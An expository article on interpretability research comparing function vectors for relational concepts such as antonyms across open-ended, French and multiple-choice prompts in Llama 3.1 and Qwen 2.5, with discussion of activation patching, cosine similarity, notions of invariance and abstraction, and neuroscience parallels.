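# Whether language models represent a concept the same way across question formats

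## Concepts, input formats and the vectors compared

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It turns the text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and transforms them step by step. Interpretability researchers study the inside of such networks and try to find out what these vectors encode. One candidate is a concept like "antonym", the relation between a word and its opposite. The same antonym problem can be written as an open question in English, as an open question in French, or as multiple choice. The model may well answer correctly each time, but its internal processing could still differ between formats. It might use a single vector for "antonym" in every format, or one vector for open questions in English and a quite different one for multiple choice.

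In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether language models represent a concept the same way across question formats. They studied four models, two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Their central finding is about function vectors, which drive a model's performance on tasks of this kind. For the same concept, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts are nearly orthogonal, meaning that their directions are almost unrelated.

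### One concept in three prompts

One of their open-ended English prompts gives five word pairs and then a sixth word on its own:

resistant → susceptible, classify → disorganize, posterior → anterior, goofy → serious, stationary → moving, hairy → ?

Each word in the prompt follows "Q:" and each answer follows "A:", so the prompt ends with "A:". The word "opposite" never appears, so the model has to infer the task from the pairs.

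The conference slides of Opiełka and colleagues give heureux → triste, grande → ? (happy → sad, big → ?) as a shortened example of the French version. The answer would be "petite".

The multiple-choice version has three solved items and an open one. The first solved item offers (a) optional, (b) mild, (c) con and (d) conceal for "unveil", and gives (d) as the response. The open item offers (a) conservative, (b) hour, (c) retail and (d) awake for "minute", and the text stops just after an opening bracket, so the model only has to supply the letter b. Some of the word pairs are a bit loose, since an hour is not really the opposite of a minute. Opiełka and colleagues drew the wrong options at random from the answers to other items of the same concept.

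Antonym is an example of a relational concept, a mapping between words or things. The study covers seven of them:

| Relational concept | What it maps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | a word to its opposite | hot → cold |
| Synonym | a word to one of similar meaning | big → large |
| Categorical | a word to its category | apple → fruit |
| Causal | a cause to an effect | rain → wet |
| Translation | a word to its counterpart in another language | house → maison |
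| Present–past | a verb to its past tense | run → ran |
| Singular–plural | a noun to its plural | cat → cats |

The input format is the surface form of a task. The study uses open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language (French or Spanish), and multiple-choice prompts in English. Seven concepts in three formats make 21 sets of 50 prompts, or 1,050 prompts in total. Most of the word pairs come from earlier work on function vectors. Opiełka and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the categorical and causal pairs and the DeepL service for the translations.

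Some of the three formats are more alike than others. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier preprint (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), describes how they differ. Switching from English to French changes little besides the language of the answer. Switching to multiple choice changes the answer from a word to a letter and also puts the correct word in the prompt, so the model can find it there instead of having to produce it.

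### Where the vectors come from

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Llama 3.1, for instance, the French word for "salty" begins with the token "sa". Each token becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers in an architecture called a transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process using the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far.

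Those additions come from two sorts of component. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. The other is the attention head, and a layer has many of these side by side. At the position it is working on, a head computes a weight for that token and each token before it, forms a weighted mix of what the stream holds at those positions, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the stream. Heads thus move information between positions, and in an antonym prompt they are the only means by which anything about "resistant" and "susceptible" can reach the end of the text. For the last token, Opiełka and colleagues write the whole step as

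h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + MLP_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, MLP_ℓ is what the perceptron adds, and a_ℓj is the output of head j in that layer.

Because heads add their outputs to the stream, a researcher can take the output of one head, or sum the outputs of several heads from different layers, and get a vector in the same space as the stream. That space has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A single head works in a small part of it, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily write to parts that do not overlap. Vectors from different heads could be orthogonal for that reason alone. Opiełka and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare function vectors across formats, because they sum the outputs of the same heads for every format.

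The model infers the task from the word pairs in the prompt and does it without further training. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, made the practice well known. It distinguishes few-shot prompts, which typically have 10 to 100 examples, from one-shot prompts, which have one, and zero-shot prompts, which have only an instruction. The prompts here have five examples, or three for multiple choice, which is below that typical range. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as activating knowledge that the model already has from training. Because the weights are the same whether the prompt is about antonyms or plurals, whatever makes the model give an opposite in one case and a plural in the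 other must be in the activations, the vectors it computes while processing the prompt.

Function vectors are extracted at the last token because the model computes its next word from the residual stream at that position, so any influence the examples have on the answer must reach it by the final layer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) provides some direct evidence for this choice. In one experiment it reports, function vectors were also extracted at other positions, and the ones that worked tended to occur only at colons like the one after "A".

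Only a few attention heads seem to matter for this transport. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a compact representation of the demonstrated task to a small number of heads. The function vector is the sum of those heads' outputs.

### Measuring whether two vectors are alike

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

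cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator of the cosine is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For u and w = (−4, 3), the numerator is −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the angle is a right angle. Such vectors are orthogonal, which means that moving along one makes no progress in the direction of the other. Vectors that point in exactly opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

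Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the vectors, not their lengths, so (30, 40) has the same cosine similarity with v as (3, 4).

Each of the 1,050 prompts has one vector, which gives about 550,000 pairs to compare by cosine. If the vectors encode "antonym" regardless of format, a French antonym prompt and a multiple-choice antonym prompt should have a high cosine, and an antonym prompt and a plural prompt a low one. If the vectors mostly encode the format, two multiple-choice prompts will have similar vectors whatever they are about. A low cosine is not conclusive evidence of difference, though. One reason is that an angle depends on a choice of inner product (the rule for multiplying two vectors), and Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the idea that concepts are directions does not supply one.

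The linear representation hypothesis is, informally, the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a representation space (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*). The usual example comes from some networks older than today's language models, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed direction represented gender.

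It is unclear how far such examples generalise. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects cases on both sides. In some models, the days of the week form a circle, which needs two dimensions. The relation between country and capital is approximately linear in the models tested, but the relation between company and chief executive is not, apparently because companies and their chief executives are mentioned together less often in the training text. Word arithmetic with GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

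Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the hypothesis true?" is a badly posed question, because a claim that some feature is linear is meaningful only for a specified model, location in that model, definition of the feature and set of inputs. People often conflate the claim that a feature can be read from the activations with the claim that the model uses it to produce the output, and Lee and colleagues insist on separating the two.

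Input format belongs under the last of their four conditions, the set of inputs. Strictly speaking, then, a direction for "antonym" found in open-ended English prompts is a finding about open-ended English prompts. Whether it also holds for multiple choice has to be tested, because the answer doesn't follow from the linear representation hypothesis.

### Why researchers ask

Analogy requires a mind to represent a relation separately from the things in which it first met that relation. Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983), which Opiełka and colleagues cite as a starting point, distinguishes a thing's attributes from the relations it enters into. According to the summary in *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019), two domains are similar if they share many attributes and analogous if they share few attributes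 but many relations. Sea water and sound share hardly any attributes, but both spread in waves, bend round corners and rebound off solid objects, so Roman scientists could use what they knew about one to understand the other. *Reinforcement Learning with Analogical Similarity to Guide Schema Induction and Attention* (2017) adds that analogy can yield new relational concepts, such as the fork in chess.

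Douglas Hofstadter and his collaborators offer a rival account, in which perceiving a situation and matching it to another are not separate steps. For example, what people notice about the sea depends on what they compare it with. This account also requires flexible relations, but it gives less reason to expect a relation to look exactly the same in every setting.

Hill and colleagues tried to train this ability into small neural networks. Each puzzle showed a sequence of images governed by a relation, such as a steady increase in the number of shapes, and the network had to continue a second sequence by the same relation in a different domain, such as line colour. The choice of wrong answers mattered most. Networks trained on puzzles where each wrong answer fitted some other relation, so that only the first sequence could identify the right one, reached 83% accuracy on pairings of domains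 that were new to them. Networks trained with random wrong answers reached 58% on the same questions. In a related experiment, a network that never saw the first sequence still learned to score 97% when the wrong answers were random, which it could only have done by a shortcut. The antonym items above also have random wrong options, so a model could pick "hour" without identifying the relation, because it is the only option with any obvious connection to "minute".

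The internal states of the better-trained networks also grouped by relation more than by domain. The average distance between relations was 5.2, compared with 4.4 after ordinary training, but both figures had a spread of about 2, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

From these results, Hill and colleagues propose more broadly that a word like "on" expresses one concept, abstract enough to adapt to each case. Deciding whether a plate is on a table, a picture is on a wall or a person is on a train requires quite different checks, yet it seems implausible that the mind stores three unrelated versions of "on". Opiełka and colleagues take this view to predict that a concept like antonym should function identically in open-ended prompts, in multiple choice and in other languages. This prediction is stronger than the original passage supports, since Hill and colleagues explicitly allow for "context-dependent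 adaptation". Hill and colleagues' networks also had to transfer a relation from one subject to another, whereas changing the question format keeps the subject the same.

The other reason is practical. Researchers have reported directions for truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and many other properties. They use these directions to detect a property from the model's activations and to steer the model, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change the output. If the direction depends on the question format, a detector developed on open-ended questions may miss the same property in a multiple-choice test, and steering may not work as intended either.

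Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonym pairs with English–French translations and ended on the word "salty". Without intervention, the model gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". Adding the antonym function vector from open-ended English prompts raised "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French antonym prompts instead raised "su" and "dou", the beginnings of French words for sweet, by 31 and 27 points. The vector from multiple-choice antonym prompts raised an opening bracket the most, by 53 points, and no antonym in either language was among the five tokens that gained most. That vector clearly carries something about the multiple-choice format, whatever it also carries about antonyms. This is a single query, with each vector added at the layer where it had its strongest effect in the matching format,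 so it doesn't show how general the problem is.

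## Function vectors and their near-orthogonality across formats

### How to build a function vector

Todd and colleagues started with a fairly crude test. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a set of antonym prompts with solved examples, and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12 over the prompts. When they gave the model new words without examples and added this average to the stream at the same layer, GPT-J produced the opposite 24.3% of the time. The average therefore contains something that makes the model give opposites, but it also contains everything else the stream holds at that position. A function vector is meant to keep only the part that makes the model do the task. To build one, researchers look for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the last token, and sum only those heads' outputs.

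Finding these heads takes two versions of each prompt. Opiełka and colleagues give this example of a clean prompt (the query word happens to be "clean" as well):

hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?

The corrupted version is:

house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?

The right answer is "dirty" in both cases, but only the clean prompt lets the model work that out. In the corrupted prompt, nothing systematic connects "house" with "cold" or "eagle" with "small", so "dirty" becomes less likely. Todd and colleagues corrupt their prompts slightly differently, by shuffling the answers among the questions. This does not erase the task completely, since a model can sometimes infer it even from wrong answers. Over six tasks, GPT-J still got 39.1% of the shuffled prompts right, compared with 5.5% with no examples.

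The first step is to run the clean prompts and record what each head adds to the residual stream at the last token. Averaging over the clean prompts for one task gives a mean output for each head, written ā_ℓj for head j in layer ℓ. Because the prompts end on different words, averaging removes most of what a head adds for any particular query and keeps what the antonym prompts have in common. Todd and colleagues average only over prompts that the model answers correctly.

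Next comes activation patching. The researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt but overwrite the output of a single head with its clean mean, and let the later layers compute as usual. If the head carries information about the task, the patch puts some of it back, and the probability of "dirty" goes up. The size of the increase is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

CIE(a_ℓj) = f(p̃ | a_ℓj := ā_ℓj)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

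p̃ is the corrupted prompt, y is the correct answer and f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model gives to y. The part after the vertical bar describes the patch. "Indirect" is a term from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the set of examples, the outcome is the answer and the intermediate variable is the head.

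As a made-up example, suppose the model gives "dirty" a probability of 4% on the corrupted prompt above. Patching in the clean mean of one head raises the probability to 11%, so the CIE of that head is 0.07. Patching a different head leaves the probability at 4%, so its CIE is 0.

One prompt is not enough to judge a head by, so the next step is to compute the average indirect effect (AIE):

AIE(a_ℓj) = (1/|D|) Σ_d (1/|P̃_d|) Σ_p̃ CIE(a_ℓj)

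The inner sum runs over the corrupted prompts P̃_d of one dataset d, and the outer sum runs over the datasets in the collection D, so each dataset counts equally. If D contains only the antonym and plural datasets, and the first head's CIE averages 0.07 over the antonym prompts and 0.01 over the plural prompts, its AIE is 0.04. A head that helps a little with every task can therefore rank above one that matters a great deal only for antonyms.

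The choice of datasets affects which heads rank highest. Todd and colleagues averaged CIE over open-ended tasks in English. In their conference paper, Opiełka and colleagues averaged it over all 21 combinations of concept and format, including multiple choice, where y is a letter. For the larger Qwen model they left out two datasets, the categorical prompts in French and in multiple choice, because the CIE values there were unusually high and had two peaks. The top five heads were the same with or without those datasets.

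The last step is to rank the heads by AIE and add up the outputs of the top K:

FV = Σ a_ℓj, over the K heads with the highest AIE

Most heads have an AIE of about zero, and only a few have a clearly positive one. In GPT-J, the ten heads with the highest AIE are mainly in the early-middle layers. At the last token, they attend mostly to the answers in the examples, which are "cold" and "small" in the clean prompt above.

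Todd and colleagues sum the heads' mean outputs to get one vector per task. Opiełka and colleagues also use mean outputs to steer a model, but to compare formats they sum the heads' outputs for each prompt separately.

There is no firm rule for choosing K. Todd and colleagues scaled it roughly with the number of heads in the model. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) adapts their procedure to newer models and uses 100 heads for each. The 2026 paper by Opiełka and colleagues uses far fewer.

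| Work | Model | Heads in the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | GPT-J | 10 of 448 |
| Todd and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 20 of 1,024 |
| Todd and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 |
| Opiełka and colleagues, 2025 preprint | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 |
| Opiełka and colleagues, 2025 preprint | Llama 3.1 70B | 100 |
| *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 |
| Opiełka and colleagues, 2026 similarity matrices | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 |
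| Opiełka and colleagues, 2026 similarity matrices | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 |
| Opiełka and colleagues, 2026 similarity matrices | Qwen 2.5 72B | 2 |
| Opiełka and colleagues, 2026 similarity matrices | Llama 3.1 70B | 5 |

Heads can also be selected without patching, which needs a separate run for every head on every corrupted prompt, or 5,120 runs per prompt in a model the size of Llama 2 70B. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) instead used a gradient-based method that traces the model's output back to its components. They studied function vectors for instructions and report that their method was much more efficient and produced more accurate vectors. They also consider the design choices behind function vectors underexplored. The function vector found for antonyms therefore depends partly on the method used to construct it.

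### Why function vectors looked like concepts

Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector works in prompts unlike those it came from. They extracted vectors from ordinary few-shot prompts, then added them at about a third of the model's depth (layer 9 in GPT-J) while the model processed other kinds of prompts. They scored only queries that the model could answer with ten examples in the prompt, so the results measure how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector restores.

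With no examples, adding a function vector raised accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. With shuffled examples, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 90.8% in GPT-J and from 52.3% to 96.5% in Llama 2 70B. The crude layer average reached only 9.5% in GPT-J with no examples.

They then wrote 20 templates with different prefixes and different separators between question and answer, and tested vectors from the original template in each. In GPT-J, adding the vector raised average accuracy from 32.3% to 76.2% with shuffled examples, and from 6.2% to 40.0% with no examples. The vectors clearly worked outside the original template, though results varied more than they had with it.

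The vectors also worked in running text. When GPT-J continued the sentence "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the correct antonym appeared in the next five tokens 0.3% of the time. With the antonym vector, this rose to 67.7%. Even with the prompt "The word 'x' can be understood as a synonym for", the vector raised the rate of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%. With the English–French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the target word and then the sentence itself into French.

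One might still suspect that the antonym vector does something simple, such as moving the vector for one word to the place of another, as in the arithmetic with "king" and "queen". Todd and colleagues have a neat argument against this. Suppose that a constant vector v turned each word into its opposite:

hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot

Substituting the first equation into the second gives hot + 2v = hot, so v = 0, and "hot" and "cold" would have to be the same vector. No fixed shift can therefore turn each word into the other, yet adding one fixed function vector makes the model give opposites in both directions. The vector must trigger some computation in later layers. Consistent with this, function vectors work when researchers add them in early or middle layers but do almost nothing in late ones, where few layers remain to carry out the task.

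Todd and colleagues also translated the vectors into words by feeding them to the part of the model that normally turns the final residual stream into word probabilities. For antonyms, the top words were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which are loosely related to reversal but don't answer any particular antonym question. These words don't fully account for the vector's effect. A vector constructed to match the function vector's top 100 words reached 4.8% accuracy on antonyms without examples, compared with 48.2% for the function vector itself. Even a vector that matched the probabilities of all 50,000 or so tokens reached only 39.6%.

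Todd and colleagues concluded from these results that function vectors "directly represent and trigger nonlinear execution of abstract functions". The same vector produces opposites in a list of word pairs, after an unfamiliar separator and in the middle of a sentence about a dictionary, which could be taken as evidence that the vector is the model's concept of "antonym". Opiełka and colleagues cite five later works that treat function vectors as encoding the underlying concept.

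Newer evidence still supports the portability of function vectors. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with eight wordings for each task. The antonym wordings include "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?". On Llama 3.1 8B, using a vector from one wording with another lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points for antonyms, plurals and past tenses. The largest loss was 17.6 points, for English–Spanish translation. However, Nadaf computed each vector as the difference between the average residual stream with examples and without, rather than by summing the outputs of selected heads. Every wording also names or describes the task, so the vector only had to strengthen a task already in the prompt. This makes the test easier than Todd and colleagues' test with bare words.

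These results fall short of showing that a function vector is a concept in two ways. First, the new contexts all resembled the old ones in that the model still had to produce the answer word itself. None of the 20 templates, the running text, or Nadaf's wordings offered a list of lettered options.

Second, a portability test uses one vector in many places, so it doesn't show which vector the model itself would compute in each place. A model could form one vector for antonyms in open questions and a very different one in multiple choice, yet respond to either vector wherever a researcher adds it. This model would pass every portability test while representing the task in two different ways. To rule this out, researchers have to extract a vector from each format separately and compare them.

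### Comparing vectors from different formats

Opiełka and colleagues first did this in their 2025 preprint with two sizes of Llama 3.1. They selected heads with a high AIE on ten of Todd and colleagues' datasets and extracted a vector from each of 50 prompts per dataset. Their figure compares two concepts, antonym and categorical, in open-ended English, in another language (French for antonyms, Spanish for categories) and in multiple choice.

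For open-ended prompts, function vectors grouped by concept across languages, as one would expect if they represented concepts. English antonym prompts had vectors similar to those of French antonym prompts, and English category prompts had vectors similar to those of Spanish category prompts. In multiple choice, the vectors for antonym and category prompts formed a single cluster, orthogonal to the vectors for open-ended prompts. The vectors therefore differed more between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts than between languages.

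In the preprint, Opiełka and colleagues also measured how well the similarities among the outputs of each of the 100 heads in the larger model's function vector matched attributes of the prompts: the concept, the language, whether the task was open-ended or multiple choice, whether the answer was a word or a letter, and whether the answer was already in the prompt. The similarities reflected all of these attributes to some degree, and the type of task most strongly. The concept did not play a crucial role.

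The ICLR 2026 paper repeats the comparison with seven concepts in the matrix instead of two, and adds the two Qwen models. The heads are now selected using an average over all three formats, which removes the built-in bias toward open-ended prompts. Again, the vectors group mainly by question type, and vectors for the same concept are "nearly orthogonal" when one comes from an open-ended prompt and the other from multiple choice.

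The paper reports a mean cosine of 0.90 between function vectors from the same question type in Llama 3.1 70B, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. This is surprisingly high because the prompts cover seven different concepts. If the mean is over all pairs of prompts with the same question type, only about one pair in seven shares a concept. Even if those pairs all had a cosine of 1, the other pairs would need to average about 0.88 for the overall mean to be 0.90. In that case, an antonym prompt and a plural prompt in the same format have function vectors that point in almost the same direction, and the part of each vector that distinguishes the concepts must be fairly small.

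The central claim is about similarity between question types, but Opiełka and colleagues give no average cosine between open-ended and multiple-choice vectors, either in the paper or on their conference slides. They show these similarities as colours in a matrix. On the slides, the colour scale runs from 0 to 1, so it would not show whether some of the cosines are negative. It's also hard to tell 0.02 from 0.15 by eye, and the difference could matter because 0.15 would leave more room for a small part that both formats share. The figures still support the qualitative claim, because the gap between 0.90 within a type and something close to 0 across types is too large for any plausible reading of the colours to remove.

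The multiple-choice prompts differ from the open-ended ones in several ways, including their use of the words "Instruction" and "Response" and the extraction of the vector from an opening bracket instead of a colon. In the preprint, Opiełka and colleagues attribute the separate cluster partly to the answers being letters, but in the later paper the cluster remains when the model has to answer with a word.

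### Does the choice of heads explain the result?

A function vector contains only the outputs of the selected heads. Suppose the model uses one group of heads for open-ended questions and another for multiple choice, and the AIE ranking selects only the first group. The vectors from multiple-choice prompts would then be built from heads that don't help answer those prompts. These vectors could easily be orthogonal to the open-ended ones, even if the heads that matter for multiple choice represent "antonym" in the usual way.

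This was a concern for the 2025 preprint because its heads were chosen from a ranking that did not cover all the formats. Opiełka and colleagues therefore computed the causal effects for antonyms twice, once with English open-ended prompts only and once with English, French and multiple-choice prompts together. Adding formats barely changed which heads counted as important. The top 100 heads in the two rankings overlapped by 89%, and the underlying scores were strongly correlated.

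I would not put too much weight on 89%, a careful reader might say, because the two rankings are not independent.

The English prompts go into both, so some overlap is built in. Averaging can also hide the results from one format. If patching changes the probabilities much less in multiple-choice prompts than in open-ended ones, the open-ended prompts will dominate the combined ranking. The check also covers only antonyms.

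In a more direct check, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads of Llama 3.1 70B separately for each format and compared the top ten in each list. Three heads were in all three lists. Six of the top ten for multiple choice were in neither of the open-ended lists, so different formats rely on different heads to a considerable extent. If any of the model's function vector heads represent a format-independent concept of "antonym", the three shared heads should, because they have a large causal effect in every format.

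On multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of the common heads group by concept, and more clearly than those of the six heads specific to multiple choice. The outputs for antonym items are more similar to each other than to those for plural items, although all the outputs are quite similar because the items share a format. The common heads therefore carry information about the concept even when the options are in the prompt. But Opiełka and colleagues found that these heads' vectors for a given concept were again nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

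This makes irrelevant heads a much less likely explanation for the result. The three heads matter in both settings and distinguish between concepts in multiple choice, yet their summed output points in a different direction in each setting. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than just "antonym". They concede that the heads might still carry abstract task features and format features added together, but argue that a shared linear representation should show up in the cosine. But it might not if the concept accounts for only a small part of each vector, as the 0.90 within a question type suggests, because two vectors could share that part and still have a cosine close to 0.

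Summing three heads also leaves a weaker version of the original problem, because one head could supply most of the vector in open questions and another could supply most of it in multiple choice. The matrices for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B avoid this because each of their vectors is the output of a single head.

These two matrices describe only one head out of hundreds, and the head with the highest average effect may not be important for multiple choice. One head may also not be the right number. In the steering experiments, Qwen 2.5 7B responded best to vectors built from three heads and Qwen 2.5 72B to vectors built from five, while their matrices use one and two. The evidence is strongest for Llama 3.1 70B, where the separation between question types appears with 100 heads in the preprint, with five in the later paper and with the three common heads.

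All four models date from 2024 and come from two developers. The seven concepts are simple relations between words or short phrases. Neither paper tests a more recent model or a concept whose questions need answers longer than a word or two.

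## Invariance, equivariance and abstraction

Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts produce function vectors for the same concept that point in almost unrelated directions. Whether this means the model lacks an abstract concept of "antonym" depends on what "abstract" means. The word can refer to at least five properties, each with its own test.

| Notion | What has to hold | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict invariance | The vector is the same in every format | Compare the raw vectors |
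| Invariance without the format component | The vectors are the same once the part common to each format is gone | Subtract each format's average vector, then compare |
| Equivariance | The vector changes with the format, by the same rule for every concept | Learn the rule from some concepts and predict the others |
| Transferable readout | A linear rule for telling concepts apart works in a new format | Fit the rule in one format and apply it in another |
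| Shared use | The model computes its answers from one representation in every format | Alter that representation and see whether the answers change in every format |

The order runs roughly from most to least demanding, but the last two rows don't quite fit on the same scale as the others.

### Telling the five notions apart

Strict invariance is the definition that Opiełka and colleagues gave in their 2025 preprint. A network f represents a concept abstractly if

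f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T

where x is any input that expresses the concept and T is the set of changes that keep its meaning, such as a change of language, format or modality. They compare this with image-recognition networks that represent an object in the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

A single exception is enough to fail this test. But a network that produced the same vector for every input would pass it, so the definition is only useful with a second requirement, that different concepts get different vectors. Opiełka and colleagues also check for this, which they call specificity. They concede that the most format-independent vectors they found do not meet the definition perfectly.

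A toy model with two numbers per vector can illustrate how the other notions differ. Suppose its vectors for open-ended prompts are (2, 0) for antonym, (0, 2) for plural and (−2, −2) for past tense. A strictly invariant model would have the same three vectors for multiple-choice prompts.

Suppose that multiple choice adds 10 to every number, which gives (12, 10), (10, 12) and (8, 8). Strict invariance fails for all three concepts. But the average of the new vectors is (10, 10), and subtracting it gives back the original vectors. This model satisfies the second notion because each vector is the sum of a concept component, which stays the same across formats, and a format component, which doesn't depend on the concept.

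Equivariance is more general. It requires that

f(t(x)) = ρ(t) f(x)

where ρ(t) is an operation on vectors that depends on the change of format but not on the concept. Adding (10, 10) is one such operation, and so is leaving the vector alone, which makes the first two notions special cases of the third. A quarter turn is another. It takes the three open-ended vectors to (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (2, −2). Each is now at a right angle to its open-ended counterpart, and subtracting averages doesn't help because the average is zero in both formats. Yet the change is perfectly regular, and anyone who had worked out the rule from antonym and plural could predict the vector for past tense.

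This test requires the rule to predict concepts that were not used to find it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, some linear map will take almost any seven vectors to any other seven, so finding a rule that fits all seven concepts is not evidence of equivariance.

A readout requires less than equivariance in one way, because it needs only some usable direction in the space. In the toy model, the rule "plural if the second number is above 1" works for open-ended prompts. It would still work in multiple choice if each concept kept its second number but got an arbitrary new first number, even though that model would not be equivariant. But the rule fails after the quarter turn, because the multiple-choice antonym then has exactly the vector that plural had in open-ended prompts. An equivariant model can therefore fail the readout test. The rule also fails on the shifted model, where all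 the numbers are well above 1, unless one subtracts the averages first.

Whether the model uses a representation is a separate question from all of these. A model could compute a number that is high for plurals in every format but answer without using it, relying instead on two unrelated lookup tables, one for each format. Conversely, early layers might represent "antonym" differently in two formats, and later layers might convert both into a single form that produces the answer. Comparing vectors in the early layers would then miss the shared representation. Only an intervention, such as activation patching or ablation, can show that the model uses a representation.

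### Abstraction without identical activity

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, defined abstraction in brains using a version of the readout test. They trained two monkeys to look at one of four images and then either release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images, the correct response earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, without warning, the correct response to every image reversed. After the monkeys had met the change on at least one image, they performed above chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch. They seem to have grouped the trials into two contexts.

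Researchers usually test whether neurons represent context by fitting a linear decoder to some trials of every kind and testing it on other trials of the same kinds. Bernardi and colleagues consider this test too easy to pass, because a decoder with enough neurons could separate the two contexts even if each kind of trial produced a random pattern of activity. They instead fit the decoder to some kinds of trial, such as the rewarded ones, and test it on the remaining kinds. They call its accuracy on those remaining kinds cross-condition generalization performance, and they count a variable as abstract if this accuracy is significantly higher than random patterns would produce.

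Their other measure, the parallelism score, compares the direction from one context to the other among rewarded trials with the corresponding direction among unrewarded trials. In the toy model, antonym minus plural is (2, −2) for open-ended prompts. After the shift it is still (2, −2), so the two directions are parallel. After the quarter turn it is (2, 2), at a right angle to the original. By this standard, the shifted model is abstract and the rotated one is not.

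Neither measure requires identical activity. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this with four points at the corners of a square, where one side represents context and the other represents reward. Both variables are abstract, even though all four conditions have different activity patterns. For language models, the sides would be concept and format. In Bernardi and colleagues' data, context was abstract in the hippocampus and two prefrontal regions, but an analysis that only looked for clusters of similar activity would have found it to be abstract only in the hippocampus. Work on function vectors could miss abstraction in the same way, because the similarity matrices of Opiełka and colleagues are mainly a way to look for clusters.

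The criterion still excludes much of what a decoder can recover from neural activity. The experiment has eight kinds of trial, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. An ordinary decoder could recover most of these divisions from recordings of 1,378 neurons, but very few were abstract. Shortly after an image appeared, the decoder read context from one prefrontal region with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition performance was no better than chance.

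Some evidence also suggests that the geometry matters for behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition performance for context was lower in all three regions, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and about 0.07 in the others, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not change significantly. This is a correlation, however, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that the monkeys could in principle have done the task using a large table of trial sequences, without any abstract representation of context.

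A system may benefit from keeping the patterns apart. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) asked how codes for different things can differ enough to avoid confusion and still allow abstraction. They recorded neurons in people who chased virtual prey with a joystick. A language model has a similar need, since it must give a letter in multiple choice and a word in an open question, which it could hardly do if its activations were the same in both.

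### The dispute over numbers in the brain

These definitions can be difficult to apply to a real system. People can meet the quantity seven as the digit 7, the word "seven" or a group of dots, and psychologists have long disagreed about whether the brain converts all of them into one code. In *Numerical representation in the parietal lobes*, Cohen Kadosh and Walsh (2009) argued against what they describe as a consensus that this conversion happens in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. They count a representation as abstract only if the neurons that code quantity are insensitive to the form of the input, which is close to strict invariance.

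Much of the evidence for a common code comes from the distance effect. People take longer to decide that 8 is larger than 6 than to decide that 8 is larger than 2, and the effect is mostly the same for digits and number words. In *Electrophysiological evidence for notation independence in numerical processing*, Libertus, Woldorff and Brannon (2007) looked for the effect in the brain's electrical activity while people judged whether digits or sets of dots were smaller or larger than 5.

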